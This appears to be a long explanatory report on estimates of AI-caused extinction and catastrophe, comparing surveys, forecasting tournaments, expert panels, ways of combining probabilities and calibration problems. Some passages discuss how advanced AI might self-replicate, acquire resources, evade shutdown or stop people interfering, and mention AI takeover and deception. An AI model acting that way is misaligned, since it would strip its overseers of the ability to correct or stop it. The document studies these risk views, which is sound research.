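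The answer format can matter even more. In a survey of the public that accompanied the tournament, people who answered in odds, such as 1 in 10,000, gave extinction estimates about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. A percentage scale may lead people to think of numbers between 1 and 99. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute wrote in the comments that the size of the effect had surprised the team, but expected a smaller effect among experts, who mostly had settled views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. That is plausible, but even a hundredfold drop would cut an expert's estimate from 3 per cent to 0.03 per cent.

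### What AI researchers say about extinction

AI Impacts' 2023 survey is a common source for claims about what AI researchers believe. Its 2,778 respondents received several versions of the question about extinction. In one version, 1,321 of them estimated the probability that future advances in AI will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5 per cent and the mean was 16.2 per cent. The question has no time limit and includes disempowerment, so these figures should be higher than the same respondents' estimates of extinction alone by 2100.

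The gap between the median of 5 per cent and the mean of 16.2 per cent is a sign of how much the researchers disagreed. Half of them answered 5 per cent or less, so the other half must have averaged at least 27 per cent. Across the different versions of the question, between 38 and 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. The survey can be made to sound reassuring by quoting only the median or alarming by quoting only the mean, even though both figures are accurate.

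Some critics think it is a mistake to ask AI researchers to estimate the chance of extinction, because skill at building AI systems does not give them special knowledge of the long-term effects on society. A team at University College London instead asked more than 4,000 AI researchers about their concerns. Ananya Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the answers differed greatly from the headlines about doom. Both kinds of survey can be right, because a researcher may think extinction has a 5 per cent chance and still worry more about misinformation, which is already happening.

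Other surveys measure tolerance for risk. *Safety Takes a Back Seat* (Institute for Security and Technology, 2026) reports that most of the national security experts surveyed put the risk of an AI-caused catastrophe at or above the level they would tolerate in pursuit of global AI leadership. This tells us about their policy views but not about the probability of a catastrophe, because someone who would tolerate a 0.1 per cent risk and someone who would tolerate 10 per cent could give the same answer.

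*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models answered AI Impacts' question. The 10% figure falls between the human median and mean. It adds little independent evidence, since the models learned from human writing, which probably included reports of the earlier surveys.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Its questions defined catastrophe as the death of more than a tenth of humanity. The next table gives the median forecasts for harm caused by AI, as Hadshar reports them.

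| Outcome and group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, 88 superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe, 30 AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| Extinction, 88 superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction, 29 AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |

Later papers often quote a single figure of about 3 per cent for extinction, which was the median of only 29 AI experts in the tournament. Saeri and colleagues, for example, attribute it to the tournament's "forecasters". Three times as many superforecasters answered the same question, and their median was about an eighth as high. Anyone who takes a starting probability from the tournament should therefore give both numbers. The groups were much further apart on extinction by 2030, for which the experts' figure was 200 times the superforecasters'.

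The participants also estimated the risk from all causes combined. The median expert across all fields in the tournament gave a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and a 6 per cent chance of extinction by 2100. The median superforecaster gave 9 per cent and 1 per cent.

Reciprocal scoring, which rates forecasters on how well they predict other people's answers, appeared to favour the lower estimates. The top-scoring fifth of AI experts gave a median estimate of 0.24 per cent for extinction by 2100, less than a tenth of the figure for all AI experts, but this group contained just five people. Superforecasters also scored better than experts, mainly because they were better at predicting other superforecasters. They belong to a small community whose members often discuss forecasts with one another, so their scores could reflect familiarity with their colleagues' opinions more than insight into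 AI.

After the tournament, the organisers asked participants how likely extinction by 2100 would be if artificial general intelligence (AGI) arrived by 2070. They defined AGI roughly as AI that could cheaply replace human labour or transform the world as profoundly. Among those who answered, the superforecasters' median rose from 0.225 to 1 per cent, and the AI experts' from 2 to 6 per cent. This suggests that doubts about whether AGI would arrive in time had lowered the original estimates. But the follow-up question, as Hadshar quotes it, did not specify that AI had to cause the extinction, so some participants may have included nuclear war or other dangers. If they did, the increase overstates the effect of AGI.

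Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that in four months of discussion neither specialists nor superforecasters materially changed the other group's views. In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together people chosen for their opposing views. The concerned group gave a 20 per cent chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100, and the sceptics gave 0.12 per cent. Because the organisers selected for disagreement, these figures are not estimates of what experts or superforecasters in general believe. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found specialists and superforecasters about equally accurate on 38 questions with answers by mid-2025, so early results do not settle which of these two groups to trust.

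### A panel that answers repeatedly

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) questions the same people repeatedly over three years, which makes it possible to track changes in their opinions. In the ninth round, from 19 May to 10 June 2026, panellists considered the tournament's definition of catastrophe again. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives separate results for two scenarios. In the slow scenario, AI in 2030 is only a capable assistant to human workers. In the rapid one, it matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical tasks.

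| Median expert's chance that AI kills over 10% of humanity | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament, 2022 | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
| LEAP, 2026, slow progress | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| LEAP, 2026, rapid progress | 1% | 5% | 10% |

The estimate for 2100 is five times as high if progress is rapid. That is still slightly below the figure the tournament's experts gave in 2022 with no assumption about progress. The panels had different members, so the comparison shows how much an estimate can depend on which experts are asked, not that experts have become less worried. The LEAP experts also estimated the risk of such a catastrophe from any cause. The median expert attributed about two-thirds of that risk this century to AI in the rapid scenario and about 30 per cent in the slow one.

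Superforecasters become more worried than experts when the threshold for harm is much lower. Panellists estimated the chance that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62 per cent, the median superforecaster 70 per cent and the median member of the public 35 per cent. Forecasters most often expected the event to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Superforecasters therefore expect serious accidents and attacks, but they have doubted that AI will kill hundreds of millions of people.

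The same round covered damage to political institutions. In the rapid scenario, the median expert gave about a 25 per cent chance that two of eight large democracies, including the United States, India and Germany, would become authoritarian by 2040. The question uses the Economist Intelligence Unit's Democracy Index to classify countries.

Readers can misunderstand a panel's results if they do not check what it was predicting. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts what share of panellists would later say that the world most resembled a rapid scenario for 2030. The average answer was 23 per cent, which the Institute first reported as a 23 per cent chance of the scenario happening. An expert could expect a minority of colleagues to choose the scenario while thinking it almost impossible. The Institute corrected its report after a critic pointed out the error.

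### The Delphi study of 24 risks

Saeri and colleagues asked about a shorter period and a lower level of harm. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries through invitations, colleagues' recommendations, professional networks and an open self-nomination form. Each expert had at least two years of relevant work or three substantial contributions to research on AI risk. In the two channels where the team could track responses, 163 of 826 people (about 20 per cent) completed the survey. The survey had three rounds, in September, October and November 2025, and 214 participants completed all three.

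For each risk, experts divided 100 percentage points among the scale's five levels of harm, once for each of two scenarios. Under "business as usual", organisations and governments continue their existing practices without adding measures against AI risk. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce it. The table gives the average probability of a catastrophic outcome for the five risks that experts rated most severe.

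| Risk | Business as usual | 95% interval | Pragmatic mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% | 12% |
| Power centralisation | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% | 11% |
| Competitive dynamics | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% | 7% |
| False information | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% | 5–10% |

Mitigations reduced the number of risks with at least a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe from 18 to five: the first three in the table, environmental harm (12 per cent), and inequality and unemployment (11 per cent). All 24 risks still had at least a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe.

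The intervals in the table estimate how much the panel's average might vary with a different sample of similar experts. Some risks with averages just above 10 per cent, such as false information, could fall below that level with another sample. The intervals do not show the range of individual opinions, which was wide, or a range for the true probability of catastrophe. Saeri and colleagues state that the averages describe "expert belief rather than calibrated real-world frequencies".

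The averages may also be high because the participants were specialists in AI risk, not forecasters with a proven record, and people who volunteer for such a study may be unusually concerned. Each expert rated only risks in their own areas, so the number of ratings varied from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for lack of transparency. Specialists might exaggerate the dangers they study, though there is some evidence against this. Excessive reliance on AI came eighth when all 272 participants chose their three greatest concerns from the full list, but only twentieth for severity when rated by people with expertise in it.

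The panel's estimates under the mitigation scenario suggest that it thought ordinary measures could prevent a large part of the harm. The estimates do not show which measures, because the researchers deliberately kept the description short, and one participant may have imagined more safety testing by companies and another binding laws. The largest reductions, about ten percentage points, were for risks that started high, but those risks also had the most room to fall.

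### Whether the Delphi answers fit together

If 18 independent risks each had a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe, the chance of at least one within five years would be

1 − 0.9¹⁸ = 85%.

Using the five figures in the table and 10 per cent for the other 13 risks raises the chance of at least one catastrophe to 91 per cent. Even with mitigations, 24 independent risks at the reported levels would give a chance of at least 80 per cent. If catastrophe meant a million deaths, a chance that high would be an extraordinary forecast for the period to 2030. Saeri and colleagues do not make this forecast, because they did not ask for the chance of at least one catastrophe, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

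The panel's answers set limits on the chance that at least one of the listed catastrophes happens. That chance must be at least as high as the chance of the most likely catastrophe, and no higher than the sum of all the chances, capped at 100 per cent. For this panel, the limits are 21.5 and 100 per cent. The University of Queensland (2026) told the public that the results meant "at least a 10 per cent chance" of catastrophic harm, which is true but lower than the 21.5 per cent minimum that the answers imply.

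Overlap between the categories lowers the figure from 85 per cent. If AI helped someone make a biological weapon, the deaths could count under both weapons and dangerous capabilities. They might also count under competitive dynamics if a developer had released the model too early to beat a rival, and under governance failure if regulators had missed it. These last two categories describe conditions that make disasters more likely, so the harm they cause will often be counted under another category too. If the 18 categories amounted to five independent dangers at 10 per cent each, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 41 per cent.

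Dependence between the risks also lowers the chance of at least one catastrophe, even if no event is counted twice. Suppose there is a 25 per cent chance that AI proves hard to control. If it does, each of the 18 risks has a 34 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe; otherwise, each has a 2 per cent chance. Each risk still has a 10 per cent chance overall, but the chance of at least one catastrophe is 48 per cent. It is lower because the bad outcomes are concentrated in the same futures, which leaves more futures with none.

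However, dependence does not change the expected number of catastrophic categories, which is 1.8 for eighteen risks at 10 per cent each. In the example above, the expected number is about six if AI proves hard to control and about 0.4 if it does not. Someone who finds 1.8 too high for a five-year period must therefore think that the categories overlap, that the scale counts relatively modest harms as catastrophic, or that the panel's probabilities are too high.

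The scale probably explains a good deal of the high probabilities in the Delphi study, because it counts $100 billion in losses as catastrophic. LEAP's experts expected cybercrime losses reported to the FBI to reach $46 billion in 2031 with slow AI progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. If the gap between the two forecasts grows steadily between the forecast years, rapid progress would add about $70 billion in reported losses from 2026 to 2030, and that covers only one kind of crime in one country's records. A high chance that some form of AI harm passes $100 billion is therefore believable. The Delphi study does not show how much of each probability came from financial losses and how much from deaths or damage to institutions.

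LEAP's forecasts also provide a check on the Delphi probabilities. LEAP's experts gave a 62 per cent chance that AI would cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050 and, if such an event happens, a one-in-four chance that it comes by 2031. Multiplying these medians gives about a 16 per cent chance of such an event by 2031. That is less than the Delphi panel gave to dangerous capabilities alone, even though LEAP's threshold for deaths is 20,000 times lower and its question covers every kind of AI-driven event. Part of the difference may arise because LEAP asked about single events, while Delphi participants could include gradual harm and damage to rights or democracy. Saeri and colleagues also used means, which a minority of very high answers can pull up, while LEAP used medians. These differences explain some of the apparent contradiction, but there is still a real possibility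 that the Delphi probabilities are too high.

Each participant's beliefs may have been consistent. Different groups rated different risks, so the 85 per cent figure combines the opinions of people who never considered the whole list. A future study could avoid the problem by asking every participant for the chance of at least one catastrophe and then asking them to divide it among causes, with separate questions about deaths and money. Participants would then see when their estimates for individual risks added up to more than their overall estimate.

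### Individual public estimates

Researchers and philosophers often give their own probabilities in books, interviews and posts. The first three estimates below come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) and the others from Hadshar.

| Person | Estimate | Outcome | Horizon or condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Extinction | Within a decade |
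| Geoffrey Irving, formerly Google DeepMind and OpenAI | About 50% | Extinction | None stated |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70%, as reported in the press | Extinction | Within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |
| Toby Ord, philosopher | 10% | Existential catastrophe from AI | By 2120 |
| James Fodor | 0.0005% | Extinction from AI | By 2120 |

Ord's figure is 20,000 times Fodor's for the same period, though Ord includes any destruction of humanity's long-term potential. Marcus Williams's estimate of 70 per cent covers only three years. At a constant rate, it would become 98 per cent in ten, compared with Hubinger's figure of over 10 per cent. But unlike Hubinger's, Williams's estimate applies only if governments and companies do not intervene, so Williams could believe that the overall risk is much lower if he expects them to.

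## Why experts disagree and how their estimates can be combined

The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy puts the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe at 99 per cent, while Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern machine learning, thinks it is effectively zero. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) uses the two men to show how widely prominent researchers disagree. Such gaps arise partly because people answer different questions, and partly because they have different beliefs about how AI will develop, how society will respond and what counts as good evidence.

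Differing definitions are the easiest cause of disagreement to remove. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers uses "x-risk", usually short for existential risk, to mean only the chance that AI kills everyone, which leaves out permanent disempowerment.

The word "alignment", which broadly means getting AI systems to do what people want, causes similar confusion. According to *Why AI risk might be solved without additional intervention from longtermists*, an older issue of a research newsletter, MIRI wanted AI systems that would also build their own successors safely. The researcher Paul Christiano wanted only to leave the next generation of systems in at least as good a situation as people are in now. So two people can give different odds of solving alignment because one has a harder task in mind. But the newsletter attributes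 most of the disagreement between MIRI and machine learning researchers to a real difference of opinion. The machine learning researchers expected to try many approaches until something worked.

### The adversarial collaboration

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to find out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute ran one in April and May 2023 with eleven participants who were sceptical about AI risk and eleven who were concerned. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes the project.

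In the earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the sceptics had all given AI less than a 1 per cent chance of causing extinction by 2100, and had explained their forecasts well. Nine were superforecasters and two were domain experts. For the other group, the organisers looked for people likely to give more than 10 per cent. They started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, then searched more widely for AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject.

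Over eight weeks, participants debated on a private forum and held video calls in pairs, in which each summarised the other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31. Both groups forecast whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as either extinction or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its yearly output below $1 trillion, for at least a million years.

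| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at end | Range at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.46% | 0.0001–2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 23.8% | 2.4–55% |

Much of this small convergence had causes outside the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised theirs, but three of the six said they did so because of how governments and the public were responding to AI after GPT-4's release. Another had moved some probability from existential catastrophe to an AI takeover that fell outside the definition.

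Misunderstanding probably does not explain the remaining gap. At the end of the project, each group could list the other's best arguments much as that group did itself. Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge that there may be a deeper understanding that takes longer to reach.

Changing people's minds is also hard in other fields. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of the scholars surveyed said that an adversarial collaboration had changed their beliefs or their opponent's, 24 per cent said it had not, and 41 per cent said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, whereas the AI forecasters mostly exchanged arguments.

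### What evidence by 2030 could change

The organisers and participants proposed about 250 short-term questions that might explain the disagreement. They made quick forecasts on 33 of them and spent longer on four. The question that would most reduce the disagreement between the two sides was whether METR or a similar organisation would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could replicate on their own, acquire resources and evade shutdown.

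Rosenberg and colleagues show the effect with two participants under invented names. Blake is a sceptic and Yael is concerned.

| | Blake | Yael | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that the evaluators reach this conclusion | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk estimate now | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Estimate if they do | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Estimate if they do not | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

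A finding of dangerous abilities would push Blake and Yael further apart, because Yael would react more strongly. They would move closer only if the evaluators did not reach this conclusion. Combining their two forecasts gives about a 22 per cent chance that the evaluators do, so the expected gap is

0.222 × 30.3 + 0.778 × 19.2 = 21.7 points,

about one point less than now. On their own logarithmic measure of disagreement, Rosenberg and colleagues put the reduction at about 5 per cent.

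Evidence could still persuade the sceptics, even though the expected change in their estimates is small. Someone whose estimate is 0.1 per cent can consistently see at most a 10 per cent chance that evidence will raise it to 1 per cent or more, because 10 per cent of 1 per cent already accounts for the whole 0.1 per cent. The median sceptic would have moved to 1 per cent if evaluators found these abilities, but gave that finding only a 1 per cent chance.

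The two groups also trusted different people. If at least three of five named alignment researchers had halved their estimates, the median concerned participant would have cut their own from 25 to 6 per cent, while the median sceptic would not have changed theirs. Sceptics would have learned more if superforecasters had changed their minds.

These conditional forecasts are unstable. The organisers asked twice about a scenario in which AI kills large and increasing numbers of people in two separate events by 2030. Concerned participants' median risk estimate in that scenario was 37 per cent when they spent about ten minutes on the question and 17 per cent when they spent about an hour. The second figure is lower than their estimate without the deaths. The 5 per cent figure is therefore a rough guide to how much a single question might help.

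### What each side expected in the long run

The groups' estimates were closer when the organisers asked about a wider set of bad outcomes caused by AI over the next thousand years, including extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average life satisfaction below 4 out of 10. The table gives each group's median probability.

| Period in which a bad outcome happens | Concerned | Sceptics |
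|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None in the whole period | 60% | 70% |

The concerned group and the sceptics both gave a substantial chance of serious harm at some point, about 40 per cent and 30 per cent respectively, but the concerned group expected it much sooner. For the period before 2100, the wider definition narrows the disagreement in relative terms but widens it in percentage points. The concerned group's median is about five times the sceptics', compared with about 170 times for existential catastrophe, but the gap between the medians is 27 percentage points instead of 20.

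The two groups disagreed about timing partly because they forecast AI's abilities differently. Both gave about a 90 per cent chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant cognitive work. But the median concerned participant expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the median sceptic did not expect this until 2450. Sceptics thought that some important tasks would still need people, that robots would improve more slowly than software, and that society might not deploy powerful AI widely.

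They also disagreed about what goals advanced AI systems would have. Concerned participants argued that almost any ambitious goal gives a system reasons to acquire resources and stop people interfering, so a system could cause extinction without being hostile to humans. Sceptics accepted that this was possible but saw no convincing evidence that it was likely. They pointed out that deception and violence have drawbacks for an AI system too, and that systems trained on human data might learn human values.

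Sceptics expected people to notice the danger and respond in time, yet the median sceptic gave only a 10 per cent chance that the US government would require testing before deployment by 2030, compared with 80 per cent for the median concerned participant. The sceptics may have expected less danger and therefore less pressure for laws. The typical member of either group would not have changed their risk estimate if the requirement had passed.

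People who agree on a forecast can still disagree about what it means. Ten of the 22 participants thought that world economic growth above 15 per cent in a single year by 2070 would make catastrophe more likely, and eight thought such growth would make catastrophe less likely. Some saw it as a sign of dangerously powerful AI, others as a sign that people had learned to control AI.

### Starting probabilities and familiarity

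People can agree about every new piece of evidence and still disagree about the risk because they started from different probabilities. Under Bayes' rule,

odds after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio.

Updating on evidence multiplies the odds of a catastrophe, p / (1 − p), by the likelihood ratio. This ratio is how many times more likely the evidence would be if a catastrophe were coming than if it were not. Suppose a sceptic starts at 0.1 per cent, a concerned researcher starts at 20 per cent, and both see evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10. The sceptic moves to 1 per cent and the researcher to 71 per cent. They have interpreted the evidence the same way, but the gap between them has grown from 20 percentage points to 70. The sceptic would need evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 250 to move from 0.1 to 20 per cent.

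In the adversarial collaboration, sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes rapid extinction unlikely, while the concerned group started from what happened to large mammals on most continents after humans arrived. One concerned participant noticed that sceptics tended to list everything that must go wrong for humanity to die out, whereas the concerned group listed everything that must go right for it to survive. Either list can mislead in the way critics of Carlsmith's chain of premises described.

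Robert Aumann proved that rational people must agree if they have the same starting probabilities and common knowledge of one another's rationality and final probabilities. But *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* notes that the assumption of identical starting probabilities is doubtful in practice. Two groups can therefore still disagree after eight weeks of discussion without either being irrational. The theorem does not help an outsider decide which starting probabilities are better.

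Lack of knowledge may explain some disagreement among AI researchers more widely. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* found that many experts had little exposure to the central ideas of AI safety, and that the least familiar were also the least concerned. This correlation does not show that learning the arguments makes people worry, because people who are already worried have more reason to read about them. Gowers admits that until recently he held objections to which specialists had standard replies. He had avoided the subject partly because he feared it would force him to face moral responsibilities.

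The adversarial collaboration suggests that familiarity with the arguments explains only part of the gap. Its sceptics read material that Open Philanthropy staff had recommended and questioned specialists, but still gave estimates close to 0.1 per cent. However, the organisers had chosen people who remained sceptical after months in the tournament, so researchers hearing the arguments for the first time might react differently.

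### Rules for combining estimates

Suppose five experts give probabilities of 0.1, 1, 2, 10 and 50 per cent for the same outcome over the same period. The median is 2 per cent and the arithmetic mean is 12.6 per cent. To find the geometric mean of odds, an analyst converts each probability to odds, multiplies the five together and takes the fifth root:

(0.001 × 0.0101 × 0.0204 × 0.111 × 1)^(1/5) ≈ 0.03.

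This converts back to a probability of about 2.9 per cent. The next table shows how each result changes if one expert gives a more extreme answer.

| Rule | Original answers | Lowest becomes 0.0000001% | Highest becomes 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| Arithmetic mean | 12.6% | 12.6% | 22.4% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.9% | 0.19% | 6.9% |

The median is a good choice if the extreme answers may be mistakes or exaggerations. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration, for example, mistyped an initial forecast. But if the people giving extreme answers know something the others don't, the median discards that knowledge. Medians for separate outcomes also may not add up to 100 per cent, even when exactly one of the outcomes must happen. The sceptics' medians for four such outcomes over the next thousand years total 109.6 per cent.

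The arithmetic mean makes sense if one of the experts is right and each is equally likely to be that expert. Also, if each expert's probabilities add up to 100 per cent, the means will too. In the example, however, the expert who said 50 per cent contributes 10 of the 12.6 percentage points, and the mean would still be 10 per cent if the other four had said zero.

The geometric mean of odds gives as much weight to the difference between 0.1 and 1 per cent as to other roughly tenfold differences in odds. This suits a panel whose members have seen much the same evidence but make errors that multiply their odds up or down. If all five experts accept new evidence with a likelihood ratio of 10, the geometric mean also gives the same result, 23 per cent, whether the analyst updates before or after combining their answers. The arithmetic mean gives 34 per cent if the analyst updates before combining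 and 59 per cent if the analyst updates afterwards.

A geometric mean is unreliable when experts give very low answers carelessly. A single answer of zero makes the combined result zero, whatever the other experts answer. One sceptic in the adversarial collaboration started with an estimate of 0.0000001 per cent, and the answer format alone can lead people to give very low figures.

None of these three rules accounts for experts who have independent evidence. Suppose two forecasters start at 10 per cent, and each finds a different, independent reason to move to 20 per cent. All three rules give 20 per cent, but someone who knew both reasons should estimate 36 per cent. Experts on AI risk read many of the same papers, so their agreement usually deserves less weight than in this example, but nobody knows how much less.

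An alternative is to give more weight to experts who perform better on test questions. In a method developed by the mathematician Roger Cooke, experts estimate quantities whose true values only the analyst knows. Each expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90 per cent of the time. The analyst gives more weight to experts whose ranges contain the true value about that often, and among those experts favours the ones with narrower ranges. Experts who fall below a minimum standard can receive no weight. The analyst then takes a weighted mean of the experts' answers to the question of interest.

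In the example, if the experts who said 1, 2 and 10 per cent earned weights of 50, 30 and 20 per cent, the combined estimate would be 3.1 per cent. If the expert who said 50 per cent had earned the 20 per cent weight instead of the expert who said 10 per cent, it would be 11.1 per cent.

Cooke's method is the best of the four if experts who do well on the test questions also do well on the real question. This is plausible when engineers estimate how often a type of valve fails and the test covers similar equipment. It is much less certain for AI catastrophe, because the test would have to use short-term questions about AI or other subjects. The tournament's specialists and superforecasters have so far been about equally accurate, so weights based on its early results would do little to resolve their disagreement.

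### What a single figure leaves out

The adversarial collaboration shows how misleading a combined estimate can be. At the end, the highest estimate among the sceptics was 2 per cent and the lowest in the concerned group was 2.4 per cent. The median of all 22 participants was therefore 2.2 per cent, a figure that none of them gave. Two more sceptics would have lowered it to 2 per cent or less, and two more concerned participants would have raised it to at least 2.4 per cent. The mean was about 12 per cent. If a regulator had set a limit of 5 per cent, the risk would have been acceptable judged by the median but not by the mean.

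A single risk figure also hides the reasoning behind it. Suppose one expert thinks powerful AI has a 4 per cent chance of arriving this century and a 50 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if it does. Another thinks its arrival is 95 per cent likely but the chance of catastrophe if it arrives is only about 2.1 per cent. Both report a total risk of 2 per cent. If powerful AI then arrived, the first expert's estimate would rise to 50 per cent, while the second's would stay at about 2 per cent. A government that knew only the 2 per cent figure could not have foreseen this difference.

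Assessors could instead publish every estimate, anonymously if necessary, together with the exact question, how they chose the experts, and the main reasons for high and low answers. They could also ask each expert to estimate separately the chances that powerful AI arrives, that it proves hard to control, and that institutions fail to contain it. Readers could then see where the experts disagree and which estimates new evidence should change.

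Officials who have to make one decision will not always need to combine the 22 probabilities, because both sides may support the same precaution. One participant in the adversarial collaboration thought that a 1 per cent chance of 60 per cent of humanity dying called for the same policy response as a 25 per cent chance. Where a rule requires one number, the regulator should choose how to combine the estimates before seeing them, and should also publish the results of the other methods. Otherwise it could choose between 2 and 12 per cent to suit the decision it already preferred.

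## Whether estimates of unprecedented harm can be calibrated

A regulator who publishes both the median and the mean of 22 estimates still does not know whether either figure is close to the truth. People test ordinary forecasts by checking their calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster gives each of 1,000 events a 70 per cent chance, about 700 should happen. Nobody can run this check on the probability that AI kills everyone, so researchers have looked for substitutes, such as the record of similar events and the accuracy of the same forecasters on nearer questions.

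### How scoring normally works

From 2011 to 2015, IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community, paid five university teams to find better ways to forecast world events. One team, the Good Judgment Project, studied more than a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers, as its members describe in *Improving the accuracy of geopolitical risk assessments*. One question, from September 2011, was who would become president of Russia in 2012. Such questions soon have clear answers, so the organisers could score each volunteer many times.

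A scoring rule turns a forecast and its outcome into a penalty. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. The logarithmic score, written here as a penalty, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

| Stated probability | Brier penalty if it happens | Brier penalty if it does not | Log penalty if it happens | Log penalty if it does not |
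|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 1.20 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 0.0001 | 4.6 | 0.01 |
| 0.0001% | 1.00 | Almost 0 | 13.8 | 0.000001 |

Under both rules, forecasters minimise their expected penalty by stating what they believe. The rules differ most in how they treat confident mistakes. Someone who gives 0 per cent to an event that then happens gets a Brier penalty of 1 but an infinite logarithmic penalty.

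Scoring rules that reward honest forecasts about elections don't work for extinction. Forecasters can collect a reward only if humanity survives, and in that case a forecast of zero scores best, so the rules reward everyone for saying that extinction is impossible. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who led much of the research on forecasting, tells forecasters to choose an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that waiting is not a satisfactory method when the forecast is the death of all humans. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, also describe forecasting tournaments as a poor fit for existential risk, because feedback on accuracy is slow and there are no good short-term proxies for the long-run outcome.

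### What quiet years can show

Survivors of a catastrophe could score earlier forecasts of it, but years without a catastrophe provide very little evidence about the risk. Suppose the yearly risk is either 0.1 per cent or 1 per cent. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is 0.999¹⁰, or 99.0 per cent, in the first case and 0.99¹⁰, or 90.4 per cent, in the second. The likelihood ratio is about 1.09 in favour of the lower risk. Someone who initially thought the two risks equally likely would now give the lower one a probability of 52 per cent.

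At this rate, it would take about 330 years without a catastrophe to favour the lower figure by a factor of 20. A single catastrophe within the first ten years would favour the higher figure by a factor of almost 10, but people want the estimate in order to prevent such a catastrophe.

Only very high estimates for the near future can be seriously tested. If one estimate of the chance of catastrophe within three years is 70 per cent and another is 0.1 per cent, three years without a catastrophe favour the lower estimate by a factor of about 3.3. If the estimates were instead 10 per cent and 0.1 per cent within ten years, ten years without a catastrophe would favour the lower one by a factor of only 1.11.

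Even this weak evidence assumes a constant yearly risk, which is doubtful for AI.

### Reference classes as a substitute for data

When an event has no record of its own, analysts can use the record of similar events. Insurers, for example, estimate a driver's chance of an accident from the accidents of comparable drivers, who form the reference class. Zach Freitas-Groff, in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* (2023), applied this method to AGI that surpasses humans. He collected classes of events that its arrival might belong to and measured how often the events in each class led to extinction or something like it. The table gives his results for a fifty-year period.

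| Reference class | What he measured | Range | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a much more intelligent species | Share of other species that died out | 0–67% | 6.7% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | Chance of human extinction per invention | 0.6–6.3% | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | Almost 0–58.5% | 2.3% |
| AI systems so far | Chance of killing eight billion people | 0–0.10% | 0.07% |
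| Other alleged extinction threats, such as asteroids | Chance of human extinction | 0–0.056% | 0.005% |

The starting probability that AI causes human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how the reference classes were combined. The average for the class of intelligent species is more than 1,200 times the average for other alleged extinction threats, so an estimate based on one of these two analogies depends mostly on which one the analyst chooses.

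Choices within a class also affect the estimate. No invention has caused human extinction, so the observed rate is zero, and Freitas-Groff used a standard statistical adjustment to avoid concluding that the risk is zero. In its simplest form, the adjustment estimates the rate as 0.5 / (n + 1) after n inventions without an extinction. An analyst who lists ten threatening inventions gets 4.5 per cent, and one who lists 80 gets 0.6 per cent. Freitas-Groff acknowledges that the result depends entirely on the length of the list and the form of the adjustment, and that what belongs on the list is a matter of opinion.

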